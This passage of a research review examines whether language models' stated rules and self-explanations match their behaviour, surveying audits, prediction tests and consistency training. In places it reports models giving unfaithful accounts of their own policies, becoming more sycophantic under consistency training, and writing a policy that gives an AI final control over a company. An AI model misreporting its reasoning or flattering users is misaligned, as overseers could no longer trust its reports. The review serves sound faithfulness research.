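The comparison with uncited features is also weaker evidence against the self-reports than it looks. In the advisor task, it compares the highest of 15 uncited scores with the lowest of three cited scores, so chance variation favours the uncited features. If all 18 fields had the same 50% chance of changing the decision and all the trials were independent, at least one uncited field would still beat the weakest cited one about 98% of the time. The bias is smaller in practice because repeated trials at temperature zero vary less than this. On average, the three cited fields had a necessity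 score of 0.584, slightly above the 0.561 for the three highest-scoring uncited fields. The models therefore left out features that were about as influential as the ones they cited.

The risk task gives the clearest example of a misleading pattern. Models cited attempted jailbreaks, when present, more often than any other feature, but harmful requests and requests for illegal advice influenced the rating more by both measures. This tendency to cite jailbreaks could direct a reviewer to the wrong passage.

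More reasoning helped GPT-5.4 select features. In the advisor task, the share of responses that left out a feature with a higher sufficiency score fell from 76% without reasoning to 40% at the highest reasoning setting. The order of the cited features improved less steadily. Its correlation with necessity rose from 0.194 without reasoning to 0.452 at the medium setting, then fell to 0.353 at the highest.

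### Stated safety policies

A stated policy resembles a classification rule more closely than a list of features does, because it predicts what the model will do. In *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?*, Mittal (2026) asked four models for their policies on 45 categories of request, such as threats, copyright infringement and risky financial advice. Each policy had to include the model's default response, its conditions for refusing and for complying, whether the framing of a request mattered, and a one-sentence summary. The prompt included a warning that the answers would be tested against the model's behaviour.

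DeepSeek-V3.1, which was also one of the four audited models, classified each policy as absolute, conditional or adaptive. Under an absolute policy, the audited model refuses every request in the category. Under a conditional policy, it allows stated exceptions, and under an adaptive one, its response also depends on how the request is framed. The score is the share of testable predictions that matched the model's responses, averaged over categories. Mittal excluded categories where the policy was too vague to test or the model refused to describe it.

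| Model | Categories with an absolute policy | Categories with no testable policy | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20 | 13 | 0.800 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 0 | 0.545 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 34 | 0 | 0.294 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 36 | 0 | 0.245 |

Some mismatches are clear. DeepSeek-V3.1's stated rule was to always refuse requests for religious proselytizing, but it wrote a Facebook post promoting Hinduism when asked. Other mismatches may reflect a disagreement about what a category covers. All four models had a stated rule of always refusing requests for dangerous advice about poisoning animals, but one test prompt in that category was a request for a list of ten endangered fish and how to catch them. A rule about poisoning could reasonably exclude that request.

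The audit can't show whether consistent policies were more accurate. Mittal asked for each policy three times, with the same wording and at temperature zero, and kept the longest usable answer without scoring agreement among the three. Keeping the longest answer could also hide refusals, because a reply such as o4-mini's "I'm sorry, but I can't share that" is shorter than almost any real description.

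The Symbolic-Neural Consistency Score also depends less on the stated policies than its name suggests. All the mismatches came from *SORRY-Bench* (2024), a set of prompts for testing whether models refuse unsafe requests. Mittal assumed that these prompts met none of the exceptions the models had stated, so absolute, conditional and adaptive policies all predicted refusal. The score on any given set of these prompts is therefore the model's refusal rate. o4-mini scored highest largely because it refused most often, and its score falls to 0.568 if the 13 categories without a testable policy count against it.

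In some categories, the models faced different prompts. For copyright, GPT-4.1 stated an adaptive policy and scored 1.00 by refusing ten prompts, while o4-mini's score of 0.59 also covered reworded versions of the prompts.

### Behaviour has to be reconstructed too

These comparisons also depend on how researchers estimate what influenced the model. Freedman and Toni tried two alternatives to their regression. One allowed a two-level advantage to count for more or less than twice a one-level advantage, and the other estimated the choice separately for each combination of differences. In the three main themes, any two of the methods gave the same driver in 93% to 96% of cases, and the attributes the model named matched each method's results about equally often. The choice of regression therefore can't explain most of the mismatches.

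Pawar and colleagues' estimates depended more on the method. Replacing the top-ranked risk in a prompt with a different kind of risk changed the rating 70.6% of the time, while replacing it with another example of the same kind changed the rating 31.1% of the time. With same-kind replacements, the three cited features had nearly equal scores. In the advisor task, ranking the three cited features by necessity and by sufficiency produced orders with an average correlation of only 0.18 to 0.35, depending on the model. A ranking that closely followed one order would therefore often have to differ from the other.

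Changing one feature at a time also misses combinations. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this limit in *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, where they measure influence by how often an answer changes when they replace one part of the input. Testing every combination would solve the problem, but 18 client fields have 262,144 subsets. For a rule like "contains 'card' or 'dog'", the experimenter would at least have to remove both words together from an input that contains both.

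Better tests alone cannot settle whether an explanation is faithful. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that each of three established measures of faithfulness can rank two explanations in the opposite order from another of the three. One measure checks whether the cited features are enough to support the output, and another checks whether the output depends on them. They argue that the word "faithful" doesn't specify which of these properties an explanation claims to have, so researchers have to justify their choice by the explanation's purpose. For example, someone who wants to know how to reverse a decision needs features that would change it, and a feature that merely supports the decision may not help.

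A model's behaviour may vary too much to provide a single standard for checking its stated rules. In Mittal's audit, GPT-4.1 refused 67% of the original SORRY-Bench prompts but only 23% of the versions altered by changes such as slang, misspelling or translation. Even if the model stated its policy consistently, a policy that ignores wording could not accurately describe both sets of responses.

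## What disagreement between stated rules shows

Suppose a model states its rule as "contains 'lizard'" under one prompt and "starts with 'lizard'" under another. The two rules give different labels to a *discriminating input* such as "green lizard table spoon cloud", which the first labels True and the second labels False. A fixed rule can give each list only one label, so at most one of the stated rules fully describes how the model labels lists.

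When two stated rules seem to contradict each other, at least one must be wrong if they really conflict, the model follows a single rule, and that rule stays the same from one prompt to the next. Any of these conditions can fail without the model misreporting anything. Even when they all hold, the contradiction doesn't show which stated rule is wrong, and one of them may be exactly right. Agreement never supports as firm a conclusion, because ten matching rules can all be wrong.

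### Disagreement without a false report

Two rules that look different may be equivalent. In *Self-Consistency of Large Language Models under Ambiguity*, Bartsch, Jorgensen and colleagues (2023) asked models for the formulas behind number sequences. One worked example in their prompt gives the formula for a run of ones as x^0, and another gives it as 5^(0·x). A judge that compared the formulas as text would count two rules.

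Stated rules can also differ in detail. If nine of a model's answers give the rule as "contains 'card'" and one gives it as "contains 'card' in lower case", all ten may be accurate.

Some mismatches between a broad account and a detailed one are a problem, however. Teofili and colleagues had their models score the importance of whole fields in the records and of single words. They then ranked the fields by the average score of their words, and this ranking often had almost no correlation with the ranking from the field scores. Even an accurate model would show some mismatch, because averaging lowers the score of a field in which only one word is decisive, such as "D850" in a camera's name.

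Several rules may fit the labelled examples. If "card" is the first word of every list labelled True and appears in no other list, then "contains 'card'" and "starts with 'card'" both fit. A model that learns from examples in the prompt works out a rule separately in each context, so it may follow the first rule in one run and the second in the next, and describe each correctly.

Some models may use different rules for different inputs. For example, a model might label short lists by whether they contain "card" and long lists by their first letter. If some of its stated rules mention "card" and others mention the first letter, each describes part of what the model does.

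Asking for a rule can also change the process that the answer describes. This seems to have happened to the people in *When to Call an Apple Red*. Those asked for their colour threshold before seeing any pictures applied a threshold of about 33%, while those asked afterwards applied one of about 26%. Both groups stated roughly double the threshold they applied, so their answers differed but were about equally faithful. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* found that asking for a one-sentence explanation moved most models' risky choices closer to those of an ideally rational agent, while asking for a mathematical explanation often moved them away again. Two apparently neutral prompts could therefore lead a model to decide in different ways.

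### Number sequences with two right answers

At the 2023 BlackboxNLP workshop, Bartsch and colleagues presented an early test of explanations in cases where more than one answer is correct. One of their sequences is 7, 11, 15. If the rule is to multiply a counter by 4 and add 3, the next number is 19. Another rule multiplies the counter by 3 and sets the last two binary digits of the result to 1. This turns 6, 9, 12 and 15 into 7, 11, 15 and 15, so the next number is 15 again.

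Bartsch and colleagues gave the models the eight templates that all the formulas came from. At temperature zero, the models generated the next number in a sequence in one context and the sequence's formula in another. The researchers counted the two answers as consistent if the formula produced both the sequence and the model's next number.

| Model | Consistent answers | Expected if the model chose among valid answers at random |
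|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 | 66.9% | 8.5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 74.7% | 10.0% |
| GPT-4 | 82.2% | 15.2% |

If a model continues the sequence with 19 and then gives the binary formula, each answer is correct but the two contradict each other. Other inconsistencies were probably plain mistakes, since GPT-4 gave the intended formula only 59% of the time on sequences with only one valid continuation. The study also compared one explanation with one continuation, whereas the test of articulation consistency compares explanations with each other.

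The models' choices among valid rules were surprisingly stable, and telling them to choose at random had little effect on the share of consistent answers. The researchers could see token probabilities only for text-davinci-003, which usually gave the other correct continuations higher probabilities than all the wrong ones. They conclude that even consistent models compute several possible answers. But the median log probability of these alternatives was about −13.8, which is roughly one in a million if the logarithms are natural. An answer that unlikely would almost never appear in a consistency test.

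Newer models also favour a few of the available answers. In *HypoSpace*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) gave models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro observations with many valid explanations, all listed in advance. The models often proposed explanations that fitted the observations, but increasingly repeated the same few as the number of valid explanations grew.

If a rule appears in a fraction ε of a model's articulations, the chance that it appears in none of N independent articulations is (1 − ε)^N. A rule that appears in 2% of articulations will be absent from all of ten articulations 82% of the time, and from all of sixty 30% of the time. Ten identical articulations are therefore weak evidence that the examples allow only one rule. Writing the plausible alternatives as code and checking which fit the examples is a better test.

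### What prompting strategies change

Teofili and colleagues' three prompts produced different rankings of the fields that mattered to a decision. For GPT-5 and Llama 3.1 8B, the prompts with step-by-step reasoning or worked examples gave significantly more faithful rankings than the plain prompt. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the choice of prompt made little difference to faithfulness, even though the rankings often differed between prompts. So prompts can disagree without one being much more faithful than the others. Each prompt asked for the decision and the explanation in the same reply, so the prompt could have changed how the model decided as well as what it reported.

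A prompt can also make explanations look better without making them more faithful. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) asked ten Llama and Qwen models to classify a text, then edit it as little as possible to reverse their own classification. An edit was faithful if the model classified the new text differently. The plain prompt contained only the request for the edit. A second version kept the original classification in the conversation, and a third had the model list the words responsible for its classification and change only those.

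The third prompt produced the most convincing edits. In 15 of 20 combinations of model and task, its edits overlapped most with the evidence that human annotators had marked. The results on faithfulness are more mixed, although Kalyvas and colleagues say that this prompt lowered it. The third prompt was less faithful than the version with the conversation history in 13 of the 20 combinations, but less faithful than the plain prompt in only 9. On average, its edits reversed the classification 62.9% of the time, compared with 61.8% for the plain prompt and 65.4% for the version with the history.

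The pattern is clearest in the three largest Qwen models. On both tasks, their edits were more human-like with the third prompt than with the plain prompt, but worked less often. For the 32-billion-parameter model on film reviews, the overlap with human evidence rose from 42.5% to 60.2%, while the share of successful edits fell from 92.0% to 82.4%. An experimenter who resolved disagreements by choosing the explanation that looked most sensible would have chosen the less faithful prompt.

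### Majority votes

If an experimenter resolves disagreement by taking the most common articulation, the result depends on which prompts they happened to write. In the earlier example, six of the ten articulations were "contains 'lizard'", all from three of the five prompts. Three were "mentions an animal", two of them from a single prompt. Adding two more prompts that each produce "mentions an animal" twice would bring its count to seven and make it the most common articulation, without any change in the model.

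Voting helps when articulations are more likely to be right than wrong and their errors are independent. If eleven articulations are each correct 60% of the time, and the wrong ones all state the same rule, the majority is correct about 75% of the time, but this falls to about 25% if each is correct only 40% of the time. If the model uses two rules, the vote discards one of them.

Teofili and colleagues made better use of votes by using them only to choose which features to test. Their method, Ellmer, takes the features that a model names most often across the three prompts and changes them to see whether the decision changes. The resulting explanations were much more faithful than the model's own and nearly as faithful as those from a full search, which takes far more computation. An experimenter could likewise treat the most common articulations as candidate rules to test.

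### When framing may change the state itself

*LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (Szeider, 2026) tested whether models' self-reports change when only the framing of a situation changes. GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 tried to submit data to a system that rejected every attempt with a new requirement. With each action, they had to rate how aversive their current state was, from 1 (at ease) to 7 (maximum distress). They could also use a tool that was described as relieving "processing strain" but had no effect on the task.

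After a model used this tool, its next rating was 1.17 points lower on average. The drop ranged from 0.38 points for GPT-5.1 to 1.52 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. With a neutral tool for checking the system's status, the drops ranged from zero to 0.57. The description alone was enough to produce the effect, since the average drop was 1.29 points with the same description but a neutral message after use. Telling the models explicitly to ignore such language and rate only task progress didn't remove the drop for Gemini 2.5 Pro or Grok 4, while Claude Opus 4.5 stopped using the tool.

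Part of the drop may have occurred because the relief tool's description told models to use it when they noticed strain, when their ratings may have been unusually high and likely to fall anyway. The neutral tool's description had no such advice, which makes it an imperfect control. But high ratings falling back to normal would not explain why ratings also rose less over the whole session in the runs with the relief tool. For Grok 4, they rose by 1.26 points, compared with 2.78 in the neutral runs.

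Szeider allows two interpretations. The models may have written whatever suited a story about relief, which would make the reports unfaithful. Or the description may have changed the models' internal state, and the reports may have tracked that change. Szeider compares the second possibility to a patient who takes a sugar pill and reports less pain, which may be a true report of a real change. Either way, the ratings are poor evidence of progress on the task, which remained impossible.

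Szeider had no separate measure of the state the models were rating, so the experiment doesn't show which of these interpretations is correct. Stated classification rules are easier to investigate because the model's labels show whether its behaviour changed along with the rule it stated.

Herrewijnen and colleagues raise a related problem for tests of faithfulness. Many of these tests rely on assumptions that Jacovi and Goldberg set out in 2020. One is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. But a single model can give different answers to the same prompt, so by this standard it would sometimes reason differently from itself. Another assumption is that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. But removing a comma can change a model's answer, which makes it hard to know which inputs count as similar.

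Random sampling can produce two different answers from the same probabilities, so a difference between two stated rules doesn't show that the model reasoned differently. This is a strong objection to tests that treat one output as decisive. Repeated sampling avoids much of the problem, because the experimenter can compare how often each rule appears under each prompt.

### Finding the cause

Two models can have the same overall agreement score even though one model's disagreement comes from sampling and the other's from prompt wording. Suppose each model states a rule sixty times, ten times under each of six prompts, and gives "contains 'lizard'" thirty times and "mentions an animal" thirty times. If the first model is equally likely to give either rule under every prompt, about half of all pairs of its stated rules match, whether or not they come from the same prompt. If the second model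 always gives the lizard rule under three of the prompts and the animal rule under the other three, all its same-prompt pairs match, but only 40% of its different-prompt pairs do.

In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models ten prompts asking for uses for a plastic bottle, and sampled each prompt 100 times. The choice of prompt explained 36% of the variance in the ideas' originality but only 4% of the variance in their number. Repeated sampling explained 11% and 34%, respectively. Different parts of a stated rule could also vary for different reasons. A model might always name the word "lizard" but switch between "contains" and "starts with" when the prompt's wording changes, so the word and the condition are worth scoring separately.

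*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) compared how much sampling and wording changed the probabilities that models stated. When Llama answered the same prompt repeatedly, its answers had an average standard deviation of 0.097. When the prompt added that answers would be scored by mean squared error, Llama's answers differed from the original ones by a root mean square of 0.218. Two answers to the same prompt would typically differ by √2 standard deviations, or about 0.14, so the new wording probably had an effect. Across all the models, the average difference was 0.123, which sampling could explain if the researchers compared single answers.

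The prompts must also ask for the same thing. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) treats prompts as interchangeable only if they keep the task, content, answer format, amount of reasoning and scoring method the same, so switching from a direct answer to step-by-step reasoning creates a separate experimental condition. Averages can also hide the effects of wording. When several models rated the safety of AI responses, prompt wording explained less than 0.5% of the variance on its own, but the interaction between wording and rater explained 12.4%, because the same wording affected different raters differently. One wording could similarly affect different rules in opposite ways, so the experimenter should look at each rule separately.

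Once equivalent articulations have been grouped together, the remaining pattern suggests what to check next:

| Pattern | Likely causes | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Rules vary within each prompt, in similar proportions under every prompt | Ambiguous examples, a mixture of rules, or guessing | Add examples that only one of the stated rules fits |
| Each prompt gives one rule, but the rules differ between prompts | Different levels of detail, different questions, a changed process, or reports that follow the wording | See whether one rule is a more detailed version of the other, then collect labels under each prompt |
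| Rules vary within each prompt, in different proportions under different prompts | Several of these causes together | Do both checks |

In the first case, if the extra examples end the disagreement, ambiguity was probably the cause. If it continues, the experimenter can have the model label the same inputs that distinguish the rules several times. Labels that change from run to run suggest that the model is switching between rules. If the labels stay the same and fit one rule on every kind of list, the stated rules that contradict it are wrong.

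Researchers can test the second case by having the model label "green lizard table spoon cloud" under both elicitation prompts. If it answers True under the prompt that produces "contains 'lizard'" and False under the one that produces "starts with 'lizard'", each stated rule fits the label given under its prompt, and the change of prompt has probably changed the rule the model uses. If it gives the same label under both, at least one of the stated rules is false.

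## Testing the stated rules on new inputs

When a model gives conflicting rules in response to different prompts, its labels on new inputs can show which rule, if any, describes its behaviour. They can also show that the model doesn't follow a rule it states every time.

### From articulations to predictions

In the earlier example, six of the ten stated rules were that the input contains "lizard", three were that it mentions an animal, and one was that it starts with "lizard". The experimenter groups these into three distinct rules and writes each one as code.

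The next step is to write equal numbers of each kind of list on which the rules could differ, keeping the other words similar across kinds. Random lists would be inefficient, because a particular word appears in only about one list in 200 when an experimenter draws five words from a set of 1,000. The model then labels every list in a fresh context, without being asked to state a rule.

The results below are invented. There are 50 lists of each kind.

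| Kind of list | Contains "lizard" | Mentions an animal | Starts with "lizard" | Lists the model labels True |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "lizard" comes first | True | True | True | 49 |
| "lizard" comes later | True | True | False | 48 |
| Another animal, no "lizard" | False | True | False | 41 |
| No animal | False | False | False | 2 |
| Labels predicted correctly | 77% | 93% | 54% | |

The model states the lizard rule twice as often as the animal rule, but the animal rule predicts the model's labels better. This could happen if most of the animals in the labelled examples were lizards. "Lizard" would then be the obvious word to use in a rule, even if the model had also learned to label other animals True.

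The percentages depend on the mix of lists. Always predicting True would be right 70% of the time here, so 77% is a poor score. Without the third kind of list, the lizard and animal rules would both score 97%. The fairest comparison uses only the 50 lists on which these two rules disagree, where the animal rule is right 41 times and the lizard rule 9 times. If the model had labelled those lists by tossing a coin, the animal rule would be right at least 41 times in about three of every million trials. With only ten such lists, it would be right at least 8 times in about 5% of trials.

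If all nine lists on which the animal rule failed mention fish, the model may be following a narrower rule about land animals. The experimenter would need fresh lists to test that idea, because the idea came from the old ones. Fresh lists are also needed after choosing the best of many stated rules, because that rule's score is probably partly luck.

### Agreement and prediction together

The consistency score and the prediction score measure different things, so a model's stated rules can be consistent, predictive, both or neither. "Predictive" here means that at least one stated rule predicts the labels on discriminating inputs much better than a simple baseline does.

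| | Predictive | Not predictive |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent | The stated rule is a good summary of the model's behaviour on inputs like those tested. | The model gives a stable but false account, perhaps a stock answer or one suggested by a cue in every prompt. |
| Inconsistent | A single articulation is unreliable, but one of the stated rules is useful. | The articulations support no rule. The model may have no single rule, or may be unable to state it. |

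In the lizard example, the model stated different rules under different prompts, but one of them predicted its behavior on new inputs. A majority vote would have chosen the wrong rule, and an experimenter who dismissed the model's answers because they disagreed would have missed the right one.

### Inputs that are too weak

A wrong rule can pass a test if it predicts the same result as the correct rule. If an experimenter only replaces "table" with "chair", all three rules predict that the label will stay the same, so an unchanged label supports them equally.

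Weak edits are also common in tests of written reasoning. Le and colleagues rated edits to the reasoning on a scale from 0 to 3. An edit scores 0 if it leaves the argument intact, 1 if it might interfere but doesn't remove support for an answer, 2 if it clearly weakens or removes that support, and 3 if it shifts support to another available answer. In each of four sets of questions, more than half of the edits scored 0 or 1, which they judged too weak to justify a new answer. For most of the models that had written the reasoning, fewer than 10% of the edits scored 3.

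The size of an edit is a poor guide to how strongly it tests a stated rule. In one of Le and colleagues' examples, changing bacon from a meat to a vegetable greatly alters the meaning but has no bearing on the answer.

A test also needs edits that should make no difference. Le and colleagues call a model *responsive* if it changes its answer after strong edits and *robust* if it keeps its answer after negligible ones. When the researchers edited the questions instead of the reasoning, models often changed more than 20% of their answers after negligible edits. Some of the changes after strong edits would probably have happened anyway, so the researchers subtract the rate of change after negligible edits from the rate after strong ones. For the lizard rule, an experimenter could replace "lizard" with "spoon" in some lists and "table" with "chair" in others, then compare how often the label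 changes.

Another way to avoid easy tests is to keep only inputs on which the model's behaviour is surprising. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) had one model predict a second model's answers from the second model's written reasoning. From their more varied test questions, they kept only those to which the two models gave different answers, so that the predictor couldn't succeed just by giving its own answer.

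The choice of test questions can also change how useful an explanation appears. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked people and two judge models to predict a model's answers to altered yes-or-no questions, with and without its explanation. Explanations helped both people and judges. The weaker judge usually gained most when a key term was replaced with a related one, while changing words such as "some" and "all" produced larger gains for the stronger judge. On average, explanations raised accuracy by about 31 percentage points for the weaker judge and 15 for the stronger one, which had less room to improve.

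### How much explanations help prediction

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) ran the largest of these prediction tests in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on yes-or-no decisions such as whether a patient has heart disease. Each model gave an answer and an explanation. Five other models then predicted its answer to a similar case, first without seeing the explanation and then with it.

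If the predictors' accuracy is a₀ without the explanation and a₁ with it, the *normalized simulatability gain* is

G = (a₁ − a₀)/(1 − a₀).

The score is the share of the possible improvement in accuracy that the explanation produces. For Gemma 3 4B, accuracy rose from 70.4% to 81.2%, a gain of 10.8 points out of a possible 29.6, which gives the highest score, 36.5%. The very small Qwen 3 0.6B had the lowest, 11.0%.

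The 7,000 pairs of cases came from seven existing datasets. In six of the datasets, the two cases in a pair differed in at most two features, such as age and cholesterol. Mayne and colleagues preferred real cases because artificial edits can produce medically impossible patients or test the wrong thing. For example, suppose a model's explanation for answering that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea is that the hummingbird weighs more grams. Its answer to whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill would depend mostly on its estimate of a dollar bill's weight, which the explanation doesn't mention.

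Part of the gain came from the explanations correcting a bias in the predictors. When the tested model gave the same answer to both cases, the predictors wrongly expected a change 17% to 39% of the time without the explanation, and 12% to 20% with it. The two strongest predictors gained only about 5 points from explanations, compared with 11 or 12 for the others. The gain therefore measures how useful an explanation is to a particular reader, as well as how accurate it is.

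Mayne and colleagues repeated the test for Qwen3-32B on three datasets with three versions of the prompt. For heart disease, for example, the prompts described the model as a diagnosis assistant, a physician or a cardiologist. The gains were 27.4%, 29.9% and 26.3%, close enough for chance to explain the differences. This suggests that the average gain doesn't depend much on the prompt, but it doesn't measure articulation consistency, because the model could have cited age under one prompt and cholesterol under another, and both sets of explanations could have been equally useful overall.

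Any sensible explanation might help a predictor, whichever model wrote it. To check this, the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a different company's model that had given the same answer. They used the three best models from each of five families.

| Family | Gain from own explanations | Gain from other models' explanations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
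| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |

The models' own explanations were better in every family, by 1.7 to 4.3 points, which Mayne and colleagues take as evidence of privileged access. However, the other models' explanations produced 88% to 95% of the same gain, so most of the predictive value didn't depend on the model explaining itself. In a LessWrong summary of the paper, Mayne and colleagues add that the advantage need not come from introspection, because a model may have learned facts about its own behaviour during training.

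The researchers call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors are wrong after reading it. The rate of such explanations ranged from 5.8% to 15.1% across the ten models they list. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to swerve, so the men died in both versions. Nothing in its explanation indicated that it would do this. These rates may exaggerate the harm, because they include cases in which the predictors would have been wrong even without the explanation.

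Averages also hide large differences between subjects. The gain was 42.8% for diabetes but only 6.0% for moral dilemmas, where explanations from Gemma 3 12B made predictions worse (a gain of −30.4%).

Even a perfect explanation can't make a model fully predictable if its answers vary from one sample to the next. To find the upper limit, the researchers sampled two models repeatedly and calculated the gain of a predictor that always knew the most likely answer. The limit was 77.8% for Qwen3-32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B, while the measured gains were 35.6% and 34.9%. Random variation therefore accounts for less than half of the shortfall from 100%. Experimenters testing stated rules can estimate the same kind of limit by having the model label each list several times.

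These explanations concerned single decisions. In a separate test with Qwen3-32B, the gain shrank as the second case became less like the first. A stated classification rule is broader because it should hold for every input, so a test of the lizard rule should include lists that look nothing like the labelled examples.

### Rules that no test input separates

A stated rule that passes every test could still be wrong about untested inputs. In an example from Sherburn and colleagues, the model's real rule is "contains the word 'lizard' or 'zyrpluk'", but the made-up word "zyrpluk" never appears in the lists.

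More lists from the same source wouldn't help. If the lizard rule correctly predicts the labels of 200 random lists, the experimenter can be 95% confident that it mislabels fewer than 1.5% of lists from that source. But that bound doesn't apply to lists containing "zyrpluk", which the source never produces.

Sherburn and colleagues accept that they can't exclude every such rule. They consider this one unlikely, given what models learn from ordinary text, and aim for a model that follows the intended rule as closely as feasible. They suggest requiring at least 90% accuracy on kinds of adversarial input left out of training. Such inputs can rule out alternative rules that an experimenter might expect. For example, changing "paris" to "parisian" shows whether a model responds to the whole word or just to that sequence of letters.

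Even when a model's labels match its stated rule, we also don't know how it applies the rule. It might detect "lizard" directly or compare each list with remembered examples that contain the word. These processes could give different labels to a list that contains "lizard" but otherwise closely resembles a remembered False example, so such a list is worth testing. If two processes give the same label to every possible input, only evidence from the model's internals could distinguish them.

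### Training models to match their explanations

Developers can also use the match between explanations and behaviour as a training signal. In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B in two ways. *Explanation training* changes the model's descriptions of itself to match its behaviour, and *behaviour training* does the reverse.

In their simplest experiment, the model learned to produce flips of 100 named coins with different biases. It then had to state each coin's probability of heads, p. If the model itself produced h heads and t tails, its statement scored

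[h log p + t log(1 − p)]/(h + t).

The average log score for a stated probability of heads, p, is highest when p equals the actual share of heads, so the model scores best by reporting its own behaviour accurately. If it produces 70 heads in 100 flips, stating 0.7 scores −0.61 and stating 0.5 scores −0.69 (using natural logarithms).

The researchers measured accuracy with R², which is 1 for perfect reports and 0 for reports no better than giving the average bias for every coin. Explanation training raised R² from −0.23 to 0.65 for 40 coins whose biases the model had never been told. R² reached 0.64 on ten other coins left out of this training, so the model had learned more than a list of answers.

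The second experiment came closer to testing stated rules. The model described when it would refuse requests in a given category, and another model wrote new requests that the first model should refuse according to that description. The first model refused 36% of these requests before explanation training and 92% afterwards. It complied with 99% of the requests that its description allowed.

Some of this improvement may have come from easier tests. The trained model often described only extreme cases, such as instructions for identity theft, so the test requests based on its descriptions were also extreme, and it would probably have refused them anyway. A fairer test used 400 borderline requests written without reference to the model's descriptions. On these requests, the normalized gain rose from −0.09 to 0.81, although a description that permits nearly everything could also score well if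 the model complied with most of them.

The examples show that a description can become more consistent with behaviour without becoming very informative. In one, the model was asked to write a policy giving an AI assistant final control over a company's priorities. Before explanation training, the model stated limits on discussing its own workings, then wrote the policy, and the judges found the two inconsistent. After the training, it still wrote the policy, but its stated rule for requests about human control of AI excluded things like instructions for hacking credit card systems. All eight judges accepted this as consistent, although they had been told to reject irrelevant rules.

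Pres and colleagues also found that models tended to settle on vague principles such as "be safe". To counter this, they asked for specific conditions and used judges with conflicting ethical views, who should disagree about a vague rule. They warn that the training data must include requests on both sides of a rule's boundary. If the model complies with every request, a vague rule can score as well as a precise one.

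Behaviour training cut the success rate of attempts to obtain harmful answers from 15% to 0.5%, but raised refusals of harmless requests from 1% to 10%. The training didn't make the model's descriptions useful for prediction, as the normalized gain on the borderline requests was −0.29.

Improvements of this kind don't always carry over to other tests. Hase and Potts rewarded reasoning that helped a predictor, which raised a score for detecting the influence of hints by 35 points but raised accuracy on more general questions by only 2 points. The improvement didn't extend to hints that argued against an answer. In *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025) trained models to base their explanations on the same words as their answers. The gains carried over to new subjects, but not to a different method of measuring a word's influence. Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025)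 report more encouraging results in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*. Training older, small models on one style of explanation, such as naming the most important word, also improved other styles, such as editing the text to reverse the answer.

All of these methods tie explanations to something outside the explanations themselves. A model trained only for agreement between its articulations could earn a perfect score by answering "the input matches a simple pattern" to every prompt about every rule. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that consistency training generally needs a second objective, based on correct data or external rewards, to prevent such trivial solutions. They also cite an experiment in which consistency training made models more likely to agree with users regardless of the truth.

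Rewarding a model for giving the same answer to reworded questions would also weaken agreement as evidence of faithfulness, because models that report their rules unfaithfully could learn to agree as often as faithful ones. Experimenters therefore need to know whether the developers trained the model this way. If they did, or if nobody outside the company can tell, the model's labels on discriminating inputs are much better evidence than its consistency, provided that those inputs were not part of its training.

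## Whether the model reports its own rule or infers it from the examples

A model's stated rule can be consistent and predict the model's labels on new inputs even if an outsider could have worked out the same rule from the examples. When the labelled examples are in the prompt, the model can infer "contains 'card'" from them, whatever process produced its own labels.

The difference matters when the examples fit more than one rule, though perhaps not to someone who only wants to predict labels on similar lists. If "card" is the first word of every True list, for example, the model may be checking the whole list for "card" or only the first word. A model with access to its own rule could report which it does, but if it infers the rule by rereading the lists, its answer would be a guess, and it may give the same one under every prompt.

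### People's reports and observers' guesses

People can also explain themselves by guessing. Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* that people usually explain their own actions by judging which causes seem plausible, much as an outsider would.

In one experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words and then answered questions such as naming a detergent. Pairs like "ocean" and "moon" raised the average frequency of related answers, such as Tide, from 10% to 20%. The students could recall nearly all the pairs but almost never gave them as a reason. They said instead that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mother used it. In another study, 52 shoppers judged the quality of four identical pairs of stockings. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left, but none of them mentioned its position, and nearly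 all denied its influence when asked.

Some of the students' explanations may have been correct. If 10% would have said Tide anyway, the word pairs made no difference to about half of those who said it.

Nisbett and Bellows ran an experiment that is closer to the problem with stated rules, because it compared people's reports with outsiders' guesses. Participants read a long file about a woman applying for a job at a crisis centre. The researchers varied five facts, such as whether she was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee in her interview. Participants rated her on four qualities and said how much each fact had influenced each rating. Observers who had not read the file estimated how such facts would influence them. The table gives the correlations. Each participant figure is based on group averages.

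| Quality rated | Participants' reports and observers' guesses | Participants' reports and true effects |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Likeability | 0.89 | −0.31 |
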